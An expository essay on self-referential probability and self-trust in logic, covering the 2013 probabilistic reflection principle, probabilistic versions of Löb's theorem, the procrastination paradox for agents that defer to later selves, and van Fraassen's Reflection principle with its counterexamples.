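> if P("a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b") > 0, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

Suppose P(φ) were above b. The agent would then be certain that it was above b, and so would give credence 0 to the claim that P(φ) is between a and b, inclusive. The same holds if P(φ) is below a. So if the agent gives a claim of this form any credence above 0, the claim is true, which one reader thought the strangest part of the result. This is a very narrow soundness schema that covers only claims about the agent's own credences.

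### Why such credences exist

For some sentence K, T proves K ↔ "P(K) < 0.5". To find a consistent value for P(K), we can guess that the agent's credence in K is x, assume it believes everything about P(K) that the reflection principle demands for x, and work out what credence it can then have in K. If x is below 0.5, say 0.3, the agent is certain that P(K) is below 0.5, so its credence in K must be 1. If x is above 0.5, say 0.8, the agent is certain that P(K) is above 0.5, so its credence must be 0. If x is 0.5, the agent knows only that P(K) is extremely close to 0.5, not whether it is below, so it can have any credence in K from 0 to 1. The resulting credence can equal x only when x is 0.5, so P(K) is 0.5.

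The full proof does this for all sentences together:

1. Let A be the set of all coherent credence functions for T. Each is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each sentence. A is convex (the average of two members is a member) and compact (every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that approaches a member).
2. Take any function P′ in A as a guess. For every φ, a and b with a < P′(φ) < b, write down the sentence "a < P(φ) < b".
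3. Let f(P′) be the set of functions in A that give credence 1 to everything on this list. The set is never empty. T's own axioms don't mention the symbol P, so we can take any model of T and let P stand for P′ in it.
4. Averaging two functions in f(P′) produces another function in f(P′), because both are certain of the whole list.
5. Suppose that a sequence of guesses approaches a limit, and that a sequence of answers, one from f of each guess, also approaches a limit. Then the limit of the answers belongs to f of the limit of the guesses.
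6. Under these conditions, a version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P belongs to f(P). This P satisfies the reflection principle.

Step 5 requires open intervals. If the limit of the guesses lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on the guesses do too. From that point on, the answers assign probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b", and so does their limit. This step would fail if we required exact self-knowledge. Suppose the guesses for φ are 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on. Every answer assigns probability 1 to "P(φ) > 0.5", so the limiting answer does too, but the guesses approach 0.5. Christiano reported that the group had tried closed intervals a fair bit, without success.

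The theorem guarantees that P exists, but no program can calculate it. No program can even give more than 1/2 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic and less than 1/2 to every sentence that Peano arithmetic refutes. Suppose some program did. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to "the program gives this sentence at most 1/2". Peano arithmetic can prove what value the program gives the sentence, so it proves the sentence if the value is at most 1/2 and refutes it if the value is higher. Both cases contradict the assumption about the program.

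*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers another limit, on defining probability functions for a language that combines arithmetic with statements about observations. Arithmetic cannot define such a function for all the language's sentences. It can define one for the simple observational sentences, but not for the complex sentences that made people want the richer language. The 2013 draft avoids this limit by adding P as a new symbol and constraining it with axioms instead of defining it.

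Another way to give up precision is to let paradoxical sentences be neither true nor false. *How to express self-referential probability* extends this approach to credences, so a sentence may have no sharper credence than "somewhere from 0 to 1", and uses a separate truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name. MIRI objected that the older, non-probabilistic version puts no limit on how many sentences lack a truth value, and that these include many ordinary claims about oneself. In the 2013 construction, every sentence has a definite credence, and the agent's uncertainty about it is infinitesimal.

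### A sharp threshold defeats deference

K also shows that infinitesimal uncertainty about one's credences can make a large difference. The agent's credence in K is 0.5, and K is equivalent to "P(K) < 0.5". The agent therefore thinks it equally likely that its credence is a hair below 0.5 and that it isn't. Now condition on the first possibility:

> P(K | "P(K) < 0.5") = P(K and "P(K) < 0.5") / P("P(K) < 0.5") = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1.

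If the agent deferred to its own credence, the answer would be at most 0.5. But given that its credence is at least 0.5, the agent is certain that K is false. The 0.01 band in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* does not help, because the departure from deference is fifty times as large.

No other choice of credences would avoid this. Let q be any coherent agent's credence in K, which is also its credence in "P(K) < 0.5". If q is above 0, the agent is certain of K conditional on its credence in K being below 0.5. If q is 0, the agent is certain that its credence in K is at least 0.5, yet its credence in K is 0.

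The problem comes from a condition that has a sharp cutoff at 0.5. Given that P(K) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the agent's credence in K is 0.5, as it should be. So the agent has to accept some imprecision in the question as well as in the answer, for instance by using a soft threshold, which counts nearby credences almost equally.

Conditions with credence 0 cause a separate problem, which a reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrated with a choice between two options. Let J be equivalent to "P(J) < 0.1", so that P(J) is 0.1. Option A pays 10 if J is false and nothing if J is true. Option B always pays 5. Option A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should take it. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take B, and values A using the probability of J given that it takes A. This probability is the ratio of its credence in taking A with J true to its credence in taking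 A. The agent knows that both credences are smaller than any ordinary fraction, but that isn't enough to determine their ratio. If it believes the ratio is 0.6, A seems to be worth only 4, so it takes B, as it was certain it would.

### Knowing a credence and trusting it

An agent may know exactly how confident it is and still think its confidence is worthless. Christiano described a machine that acts on the judgments of a box, O. If O outputs "don't trust O", the machine keeps acting on O's judgments, because that is how it works. But O may also judge that a machine with a different box would do better, and then the machine will try to replace itself. Such a machine could satisfy the reflection principle perfectly and still have no trust in itself.

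Deferring to one's present credences is mostly trivial. If P(φ) is 0.9, the agent is already certain that P(φ) lies between 0.89 and 0.91, and conditioning on something it is certain of changes nothing. On Monday, however, the agent doesn't know what credence it will have on Tuesday. It has to judge how likely φ would be if Tuesday's credence turned out high, or if it turned out low. The reflection principle relates only credences the agent holds at the same moment, so it doesn't constrain these judgments.

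The agent can't even know that it satisfies the principle in general. Let R be the sentence "my credences are coherent, and they satisfy the reflection principle for every φ, a and b", and apply R to G:

1. Suppose R is true and P(G) is below 1.
2. By the reflection principle, the agent's credence in "P(G) < 1" is 1.
3. This sentence is provably equivalent to G, so by coherence P(G) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.
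4. So if R is true, P(G) is 1 and G is false.

The agent can follow this argument. But it gives G credence 1, so it has to give R credence 0.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, grew out of an attempt to use something like R. The hope was that an agent with at least a little credence in its own reflection principle could condition on it and become better at reasoning about itself with each repetition. The post shows that this can't work if the credence has to be 0. It also mentions that an agent can satisfy the principle while being certain of its own coherence, but such an agent must be certain that it violates the principle somewhere, even though it never does. Another agent can be certain that it has the self-knowledge described in R, but then it lacks that self-knowledge.

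R may require too much precision. For any one sentence, the agent can be certain of an approximate version, such as "if P(φ) is at least 0.96, then I am nearly certain that it is at least 0.95". We would like one statement that covers all sentences with the same margin of error. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible for small enough margins. Christiano sketched how he thought the proof would go, but wanted someone to check it for loopholes. Another suggestion was to let the margin vary from sentence to sentence, but nobody had a good rule for choosing it.

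*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) finds a similar gap between obeying a rule and being certain of it. It adds a principle of introspection, "if I am certain of φ, then I am certain that I am certain of φ", to a minimal set of axioms. It then derives a contradiction from a sentence equivalent to "I am not certain of this sentence". The derivation requires the agent to be certain of a consequence of the principle, so it doesn't rule out an agent for whom the principle happens to be true.

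### Löb's theorem with probabilities

The LessWrong post *Where does uncertainty come from?* asks whether an algorithm can give more than 90% probability to "if I give X a probability of 90%, then X is true" without automatically concluding X with 90% probability. Löb's theorem answers the corresponding question about proofs. In 2013 Armstrong checked whether the theorem's proof still works when high credence replaces provability.

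Necessitation and distribution carry over with small changes. If the system proves φ, it can prove that P(φ) is above any given number less than 1, such as 0.999. If φ → ψ has credence 0.98 and φ has credence 0.97, then ψ has credence at least 0.95, because the two shortfalls from 1 add. Introspection holds only with a slightly lower bound. If P(φ) is at least 0.96, the agent can be almost certain that P(φ) is at least 0.95, or at least 0.9599, but not that it is at least 0.96.

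Suppose the system proves "if P(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" for some φ. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ". The system can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose P(L) ≥ 0.96.
2. By introspection, the agent is almost certain that P(L) ≥ 0.95.
3. The agent also has a credence of at least about 0.96 in "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ", since this is equivalent to L.
4. By distribution, its credence in φ is at least about 0.96, which is more than 0.9.
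5. By the assumption about φ, φ is true.

The system has now proved "if P(L) ≥ 0.96, then φ". To prove L, it needs "if P(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ". The argument doesn't cover a credence of 0.955, so the proof stops here. We could shrink the gap by using 0.9501 in place of 0.96, but introspection always leaves some gap.

Armstrong also gave a counterexample to a probabilistic Löb's theorem, since a gap in one proof doesn't rule out another proof. The system proves that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that its credence in "0 ≠ 1" is above 0.999. If it can also prove that its credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can prove that P(0 = 1) is below 0.001. It then proves "if P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", because it proves that the condition is false. The theorem would then require it to prove 0 = 1, which a consistent system cannot do. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out this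 kind of counterexample in the original setting.

One version of the theorem still holds despite the counterexample. It applies to a system that proves "if P(φ) > 0, then φ". Such a system can prove that P(0 = 1) is below any given positive fraction, but not that it is exactly 0. Armstrong didn't consider this a serious flaw, because "P(φ) > 0" is almost always true, and a system that can derive φ from such a weak condition may as well accept φ.

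The counterexample shows that an agent can have one instance of self-trust without having to hold a false belief. But it is a poor example of trust, since the agent accepts the conditional only because it knows that it will never give 0 = 1 a high credence. The sentence M, equivalent to "P(M) < 0.9", is a better test. The reflection principle makes P(M) equal to 0.9. The conditional "if P(M) ≥ 0.9, then M" is false exactly when M is false, so it is equivalent to M and also has credence 0.9. An agent that satisfies the principle therefore cannot give every conditional of this form a credence above 0.9.

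Some questions that Löb's theorem settles for proofs also remain open for credences, such as Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to prove a probabilistic version of the theorem that would cover sentences like "this sentence is probably true". Let H be equivalent to "P(H) > 0.5". If P(H) is above 0.5, the agent knows this and is certain of H, so P(H) is 1. If P(H) is below 0.5, the same reasoning makes it 0. P(H) can also be exactly 0.5, in which case the agent is uncertain which side of 0.5 it falls on. The reflection principle allows all three values and gives no reason to prefer one.

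### How the losses add up

To rely on its later selves, an agent has to accept some loss of precision for each of them. It doesn't know what their credences will be, but it can have expectations about them. Suppose each self's credence in φ is within ε of the credence it expects its next self to have, and each self knows that this will also be true of the next one. Monday's credence is then within ε of what Monday's self expects Tuesday's to be. Monday's self also knows that Tuesday's credence will be within ε of what Tuesday's self expects for Wednesday. So Monday's credence is within 2ε of what Monday's self expects Tuesday's self to expect for Wednesday. With n nested expectations, the difference can be as large as nε.

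With ε at 0.01, a credence of 0.99 can fall to 0.79 in 20 steps. At the original stakes for installing the sorting program (a gain of 10 or a loss of 40), the expectation falls from 9.5 to −0.5. The 20 small losses have turned a very good decision into a slightly bad one. (This is the worst case. Some of the departures may go up and others down, but the bound doesn't guarantee that.)

A designer can avoid this by making the losses shrink. If they are ε/2, ε/4, ε/8 and so on, the total always stays below ε, and a credence of 0.99 never falls as low as 0.98. But the precision with which each self trusts the next must then double at every step, and by the 20th step the permitted difference is about 0.00000001. The losses must also shrink quickly enough. If they are ε, ε/2, ε/3 and so on, their total eventually exceeds any limit, though it would take about 270 million steps to lose 0.2. This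 is still an improvement on the tower of theories, because a loss of precision can be divided as finely as we like, while every rewrite in the tower uses up at least one whole level.

The losses add up because each self in the chain defers directly only to the next. An agent that could defer directly to the self 20 steps away, within 0.01, would lose only 0.01 in total. The argument also assumes that each self knows the next one obeys the bound, and without this assumption it stops after one step. The reflection principle can't supply that knowledge, since an agent that satisfies it gives no credence to R even for its present self.

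### Was the result oversold?

In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky called the result a possible fundamental triumph over Tarski's theorem, but wrote that the Löbian obstacle was not yet resolved. Resolving it would require finding a version of the theory that a computer could use and working through an example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

Christiano's 2014 report, *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics*, proposes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. A reasoner with limited resources can't be fully coherent, so the difficulty is to relax the demands of logic without losing useful inferences. The report also treats a mathematical theory as hidden structure behind physical observations, so an observation can be evidence for a mathematical fact. On this view, a pocket calculator's display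 could be evidence about the product of two numbers, and a line in a notebook might be evidence about φ. But these are applications of the idea, and the report's main subject is not trust in later or recorded judgments. According to MIRI's *New report*, Christiano wanted to take this broader look before continuing with reflection and truth in particular.

A machine-learning researcher found the 2013 result interesting but thought MIRI had oversold it. He pointed out that people predict their own behaviour well enough without solving Löb's problem, and he had seen no argument that machines would be different. Software engineers have tools that routinely prove facts about programs, although no tool can settle every case. When such a tool can't determine whether a program meets its specification, it reports the result as unknown. A machine that gets this result for a rewrite of its own code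 can just try a different rewrite.

Christiano agreed that a colleague had overstated the importance of the result, but he thought the critic was missing the point, which was that nobody had a formal framework that could capture reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". People do reason this way, but that doesn't tell us how to formalize it. The critic replied that human reasoning is so far from running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems that the theorems seem a strange place to start.

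The example of program analysis is weaker than it looks. As another participant observed, the programmer usually decides the form of the proofs, and the tool only fills in the details. The tool can do this without any claim that its own proofs are sound. An agent that chooses its own successors has to find new kinds of proof and address whether its proofs are sound.

The critic's point about people is harder to answer, since people do trust themselves without a theory of how. Another researcher responded by imagining a computer emulation of the critic's brain that tries to improve itself through billions of small changes. He expected that careful human judgment would not make the emulation confident enough in each change, so it would either stop early or end up with different values. Even if the emulation were wrong about only one change in a million, which would be remarkably good for a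 person, a billion changes would include about a thousand mistakes.

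## Can consistent trust in a later self still lead to bad decisions?

An agent that trusts its later selves can do badly even if its beliefs contain no contradiction and all of those selves follow their rules perfectly. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with an agent that wants somebody to press a certain button and does not care when. It can press the button now or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons as follows:

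1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. My next self will either press it or wait, and it will wait only if it has found an argument that a later self will press it.
3. I trust my next self's arguments, so either way somebody will press the button.
4. So I can safely wait.

The agent waits. Its next self goes through the same argument and also waits, as does every self after that, so none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, after people who always plan to do a task later.

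### The paradox with proofs

In the formal version, pressing is the suggester-verifier agent's fallback action and has utility 1. Waiting has whatever utility the next self obtains, and the agent may wait if it can prove that this is at least 1. It can prove this in a theory that contains its own soundness schema. But by Löb's theorem such a theory proves every statement, so it is unsurprising that an agent using it can justify a bad decision.

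The endless series of theories in Yudkowsky's note is more worrying, because there each theory proves only the soundness of the next, and the theories can all be consistent. Let self n use theory Tₙ, and let Eₙ be the sentence "self n or some later self presses the button". Self n looks for a proof in Tₙ of Eₙ₊₁, up to some generous limit on length. It waits if it finds one and presses if it doesn't. Tₙ can then prove Eₙ₊₁:

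1. Self n+1 either presses or finds a proof in Tₙ₊₁ of Eₙ₊₂, as its code shows.
2. If it presses, Eₙ₊₁ is true.
3. If it finds the proof, Eₙ₊₂ is true by the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, so Eₙ₊₁ is true as well.
4. So Eₙ₊₁ is true in either case.

Self n finds this proof and waits. The same is true for every n, so every theory in the series proves that somebody will press the button, but nobody does. The theories therefore can't be sound, though they are consistent. By running the code, T₀ can prove that any particular self waits, but it can't prove that they all wait. No self will observe anything that refutes its belief that somebody will press the button, either, because there is always more time left.

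An agent that uses ZFC throughout cannot get past line 1, because it lacks the schema needed for line 3. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses conclusions of this kind, "A, or A is provable", and observes that they ought to be enough to act on but aren't. The paper also shows that a system can easily prove that, for every number g, the claim "g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in this system" is provable. If the claim is true, a mechanical check proves it. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. The system can formalize this argument. If it could go on to conclude that all the claims are true, it would have proved its own consistency.

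The ZFC agent can't justify waiting, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### The paradox with credences

The approximate self-knowledge of the 2013 construction brings back the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein showed this in a short technical report, *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) mentions. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the paradox takes almost the same form in that construction as it does with proofs.

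We can see the problem using only the probabilistic reflection principle. Let all the selves share the same credences P, and let self n press the button if P(Eₙ₊₁) is below 0.99 and wait otherwise. (The diagonal lemma allows the sentences Eₙ to refer to their own credences in this way.) Suppose that P(Eₖ) is below 0.99 for some k:

1. Eₖ₊₁ implies Eₖ, so P(Eₖ₊₁) is also below 0.99.
2. By the reflection principle, the selves are certain that P(Eₖ₊₁) is below 0.99.
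3. Self k presses in exactly this case, so they are certain that self k presses, and therefore certain of Eₖ.
4. So P(Eₖ) is 1, which contradicts the supposition.

No Eₖ can have a credence below 0.99, so every self waits, at least 99% confident that a later one will press the button. If the credences are above 0.99, the selves are also certain of each particular self that it will wait. Nobody could hold all these beliefs while spreading their probability only over the ordinary times 1, 2, 3 and so on, because a zero probability of pressing at each time would add up to a zero probability of pressing at all. The 2013 construction allows these beliefs by letting the agent put its remaining probability on a "time" that comes after all the ordinary ones.

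A commenter on *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* looked for a weaker reflection principle that would break Fallenstein's proof. Making the agent's self-knowledge less precise weakens the argument above. In line 2, an agent that knows its credences only to within 0.001 can be certain that P(Eₖ₊₁) is below 0.99 only if it is below 0.989. The argument then shows only that every credence is at least 0.989. A self with a credence of 0.9895 would press the button, but nothing guarantees that any self has such a credence.

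The post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds a similar result for *reflective oracles*, which are devices that answer questions about the probable outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. An agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and may do as it likes if the probability is exactly 1. An argument like the one above shows that all the probabilities are 1, so every agent may do as it likes. The oracle can then consistently report that somebody will press the button even if nobody does. This is a little better than the previous case because the agents are allowed to press.

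### Passing the reasons along

In both versions, each self justifies waiting by relying on the next self's justification for waiting. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* tells a story about a mathematician who is sure of a theorem because infinitely many people have proved it. Her proof relies on her advisor having proved it, her advisor's proof relies on an earlier advisor having proved it, and so on. A commenter on the reflective oracles post described the mistake as an induction without a base case. Each self accepts the conclusion because the next self does, but no self establishes it independently.

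The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* points out that a regress is easy to reject if the principles behind it also lead to a contradiction. The button agent's principles are consistent, but they imply something false about the future. A consistency check can't detect this because it only compares the agent's beliefs with each other. So an agent that has shown its trust in its later selves to be consistent still doesn't know whether it can safely act on that trust.

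An endless series of selves cannot all follow the rule "press the button exactly when no later self will", however much they know. Suppose self 5 presses. Then no later self presses. But if nobody after self 6 presses, self 6 should press, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every other self, so nobody presses. But then self 1 should have pressed, which is again a contradiction. The argument is a version of Yablo's paradox, which concerns an endless list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* notes the resemblance between that paradox and endless hierarchies in which each level vouches for the next.

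People who procrastinate have evidence about their future selves that the button agent ignores. Schwarz imagines a man who puts off a phone call to play a computer game because his future self can make the call. But if he is going to play now, he has no reason to think his future self will do any better, so he should call now. And if he is the sort of person who calls, he can leave it until later. Schwarz argues that only *causal decision theory*, which doesn't treat an action as evidence about things the action doesn't cause, has this instability. *Evidential decision theory* does treat it as evidence, so the man should count playing now as a sign that he'll play later, and make the call. This wouldn't help the button agents that work by proof, because they are already certain that somebody will press the button, and learning that one more self has waited doesn't change that.

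### Restricted trust and deadlines

One fix is to restrict the agent's trust, as Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories does. The agent then trusts claims that something holds at every time, but not the claim that "somebody will press the button". Line 3 of the proof-based argument therefore fails, and the agent presses the button.

There is little room to trust later selves with more than this. *2-consistency* is a property stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, start from a theorem that no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong theories that are all 2-consistent and each prove the 2-consistency of the next. They study whether the same limit applies to more complicated series that no program can list. A machine that produces its successors by running a program couldn't use such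 a series anyway.

The restriction is awkward for an agent whose goal is to get something done. The usual remedy is to give the goal a deadline. If the button has to be pressed by time 1,000, the self at time 1,000 can't leave it to anyone else, so it presses the button. The self before it can then wait with good reason, as can the one before that. The tower of theories that counts down from T₇ to T₀ works the same way. Seven selves wait, and the eighth, which has only T₀, presses the button.

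Even with a deadline, every self before the last may wait to press the button. This is harmless only if waiting has no downside. If the button has a 0.1% chance of breaking at each step and the selves ignore this, it has only about a 37% chance of still working at time 1,000.

Deadlines also help with a different problem that goes by the same name. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a game in which a player starts with $2 and can quit or flip a coin at each turn. Heads multiplies the winnings by a fixed number greater than 2, say 3. Tails on turn k wipes out the winnings and costs the player k dollars. Flipping once more always has a higher expected payoff than quitting, so a player who maximises expected winnings never quits and is certain to lose eventually. This player keeps going for a larger prize, whereas the button agent gains nothing by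 waiting and trusts somebody else to act. With a limit of ten flips, the player still flips every time and has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning, but the plan has an expected gain of about $113.

A reader of the reflective oracles post asked whether this kind of buck-passing could ever happen in real life, since every real project ends. One person answered that, even in the infinite case, people can see immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. They added that if our formal models leave this out, the models don't capture how people reason, and we should be less confident in what they imply about machines. They thought *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, gave the same explanation. Another participant found it hard to worry about the problem, because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems.

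### Discounting and small losses

A third solution is to make the agent care when the button is pressed. If a press after t steps is worth 0.995ᵗ, pressing now is worth 1 and pressing at the next step is worth 0.995, so an agent that compares these exactly presses now. A promise to press also loses value the longer it is passed on. After 100 steps the press is worth at most 0.61, after 1,000 steps less than 0.007, and if nobody ever presses, the agent gets nothing.

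The reflective oracles post reports Fallenstein's more general suggestion to allow only utility functions under which sufficiently late actions make little difference. One could then try to prove that agents with reflective oracles act optimally. A participant thought that such a proof was probably possible but wasn't sure that we should want utility functions like this. Under them, a wonderful civilisation that lasted long enough and then died out would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

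Discounting has another weakness when the agent tolerates small losses. Suppose the agent accepts any option within 0.01 of the best one. Pressing the button immediately is worth 1, and waiting one step loses only 0.005, so it waits. At the next step the values are the same, so it waits again. Each delay is within the tolerance, and the agent never presses the button.

Even an agent clever enough to notice that its next self will also wait can wait forever if it relies on that self's estimate instead of predicting what that self will do. Suppose every self estimates that its situation is worth 1. A self that waits should value its situation at 0.995 times the next self's estimate, which comes to 0.995. Its estimate of 1 is only 0.005 higher, so it passes any check with a tolerance of 0.01. Every estimate passes, although the button is never pressed and the true value is 0.

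So discounting works only if one step of delay lowers the reward's value by more than the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, the discount factor has to be below 0.99. At 0.98, the agent presses, but it values a reward 100 steps away at 13% of the same reward now. If it reconsiders its plans every minute, it will give almost no weight to rewards a day away.

This failure doesn't depend on an infinite future. With a factor of 0.995, a tolerance of 0.01 and a deadline at step 1,000, the last self presses the button, but by then more than 99% of the value is gone. The designer could instead give the whole series of selves a single allowance of 0.01. Two delays reduce the value to 0.990025, which is just within the allowance, and a third would reduce it to about 0.985, so the third self has to press. This works only if the third self has a reliable record of how much of the allowance the first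 two have used.

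## When should a reasoner not defer to its future beliefs?

The agents in the button example never forget anything or make a slip. A real later self may be tired, drunk or missing half of what the earlier self knew, and the earlier self can often see this coming. Philosophers have argued about what to do in such cases since 1984, when Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called *Reflection*. Let P₀ be the agent's credences on Monday and P₁ its credences on Tuesday. The rule is that for every claim A and number r,

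> P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r,

provided that Monday's self thinks P₁(A) might be r. Unlike the probabilistic reflection principle of 2013, this rule relates Monday's credences to Tuesday's, so it bears directly on whether to leave a question to a later self. It also implies that today's credence is the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their probabilities. If Tuesday's credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2, Monday's must be 0.55.

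### Why a good updater obeys Reflection

Suppose the agent is waiting for a parcel, and A is the claim that it will arrive by Friday. On Tuesday the agent will look up where the parcel is.

| Where the parcel is | Monday's credence that it is there | Monday's credence in A if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Through customs | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| At the local depot | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Still abroad | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The agent updates by *conditioning*: when it learns B, its new credence in A is its old P(A|B). Its credence on Tuesday will therefore be 0.9 if the parcel is through customs or at the depot. On Monday,

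> P₀(A | P₁(A) = 0.9) = (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9) / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.9,

as Reflection requires.

The general proof works the same way. Let B₁, B₂, … be the propositions the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. If the agent is certain that it will learn the true one and condition on it, then P₁(A) = r exactly when the true one is among those for which P₀(A|B) = r. The agent's current credence in A, given that P₁(A) = r, is a weighted average of numbers that all equal r, so it is r. The agent must also know its own conditional credences, or it couldn't tell which evidence leads to r. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, calls the resulting rule Qualified Reflection.

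The proof suits parcels better than theorems, because a coherent agent already gives every theorem a credence of 1 and has nothing left to learn about it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, limits the rule to empirical claims for this sort of reason.

### Three bets that lose for sure

Van Fraassen's own argument for Reflection uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. The argument doesn't assume that the agent will update well.

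Suppose Monday's self suspects that Tuesday's self will be too optimistic. It thinks there is a 0.5 chance that Tuesday's credence in A will be 0.9, but conditional on that, it gives A only 0.7. A bookmaker who knows this uses tickets that pay $100 if the parcel arrives by Friday:

1. On Monday, the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket for $70. The sale goes ahead only if Tuesday's credence turns out to be 0.9.
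2. Also on Monday, they bet $10 at even odds on Tuesday's credence. The agent wins if it is 0.9.
3. On Tuesday, if the agent's credence is 0.9, it buys a ticket from the bookmaker for $90.

The agent considers each bet fair when it makes it. Its gains and losses in dollars are:

| | Credence 0.9, parcel arrives | Credence 0.9, no parcel | Any other credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −30 | +70 | 0 |
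| Bet 2 | +10 | +10 | −10 |
| Bet 3 | +10 | −90 | 0 |
| Total | −10 | −10 | −10 |

The bookmaker makes $10 whatever happens, without knowing anything about the parcel. In general, suppose the agent gives A a credence of n when Reflection requires r, and the chance of the later credence being r is d. The agent then loses d times the difference between r and n for each dollar the ticket pays. If r is below n, the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet.

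Almost the same bets can be used against an agent that doesn't update by conditioning, with "the agent learns B" in place of "Tuesday's credence is 0.9". Counterexamples to Reflection are therefore awkward even for philosophers who don't care about Reflection, because if a perfectly reasonable person can lose money this way, the bets seem to prove nothing about conditioning either.

### Drugs, dinners and monks

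Reflection has many counterexamples. David Christensen imagined a drug called LSQ that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it within the hour, Reflection requires you to have a credence of 0.99 now. If you keep a sane credence of 0.001 instead, a bookmaker could exploit you by buying a ticket from you for 10 cents that pays $100 if you can fly, then selling it back to you for $99 after you take the drug. But losing $98.90 is better than believing in advance that you can fly, as Reflection requires.

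William Talbott's example involves only ordinary forgetting. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will eventually forget tonight's dinner but remember that you have spaghetti on 10% of evenings. Your later credence that you had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, but you'd be foolish to adopt it now, with the plate in front of you.

In Frank Arntzenius's example, the mere possibility of memory loss lowers your credence, even though you forget nothing. Some monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. The coin lands heads, and you travel through the mountains, certain of where you are. When you arrive, your memories are accurate, but you would have the same ones if you had come by sea, so your credence in the mountain route drops to 0.5. Conditioning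 on new evidence alone can't explain the drop, because it can never lower a credence of 1.

Briggs also discusses a case where obeying Reflection is right, though it looks wrong. A scientist at a small-town university believes she has made an important discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, with good reason. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that good evidence will reduce her credence to 0.01 and a 20% chance that it will raise it to 0.95, her credence now should be about 0.2. She shouldn't wait for that evidence before adjusting her credence, because she already knows the track record of similar discoveries and expects her later judgment to be sound.

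Christensen responded to the counterexamples by rejecting Dutch book arguments that rely on bets made at different times. Two people can disagree without either being inconsistent, and he argued that one person's beliefs can likewise differ from day to day. Briggs objects that inference and planning require more agreement between a person's earlier and later selves than between two strangers. For the agent with the notebook, writing down a conclusion would be pointless if its later self had no reason to rely on it.

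Van Fraassen (1995) defended a version of Reflection without relying on Dutch books. He compared the counterexamples with the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would disturb his mind. As Spohn describes the defence, a person's epistemic self ceases to exist in such cases, so there is no later self to defer to. Spohn finds this strange. The defence also doesn't help an agent that must decide in advance how much to rely on whoever will be using its notebook.

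### Correcting for expected mistakes

A more useful approach is to estimate how far the later credence will be off. Let W stand for any combination of something the agent might learn with the claim that P₁(A) = r. Briggs defines the expected error as

> D = Σ [r − P₀(A|W)] × P₀(W) / P₀(P₁(A) = r),

where the sum covers every such W. Each term compares r with the credence that Monday's self thinks is right in that case, so D is positive if r is likely to be too high and negative if it is likely to be too low. *Distorted Reflection* is the rule

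> P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

Every coherent agent obeys this rule automatically, because multiplying out the sum shows that D is the difference between r and P₀(A | P₁(A) = r). Like Bayes's theorem, the formula is useful because it splits a number that is hard to judge into parts that are easier to judge.

For example, your friend Persi, a magician, claims to know how a fair coin landed. You are 90% confident that he does, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever result he tells you. Suppose you learn that you will be certain of heads. There is a 90% chance that Persi knows, a 5% chance that he guesses correctly and a 5% chance that he guesses wrongly. Your credence in heads should therefore be 0.95, and D is 0.05.

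D is also 0.05 if Persi talks faster when he is guessing and you won't notice. There is a 0.45 chance that he says "heads" slowly, which makes certainty correct, and a 0.05 chance that he says it quickly, which supports a credence of only 0.5. D is then (0 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05) / 0.5 = 0.05.

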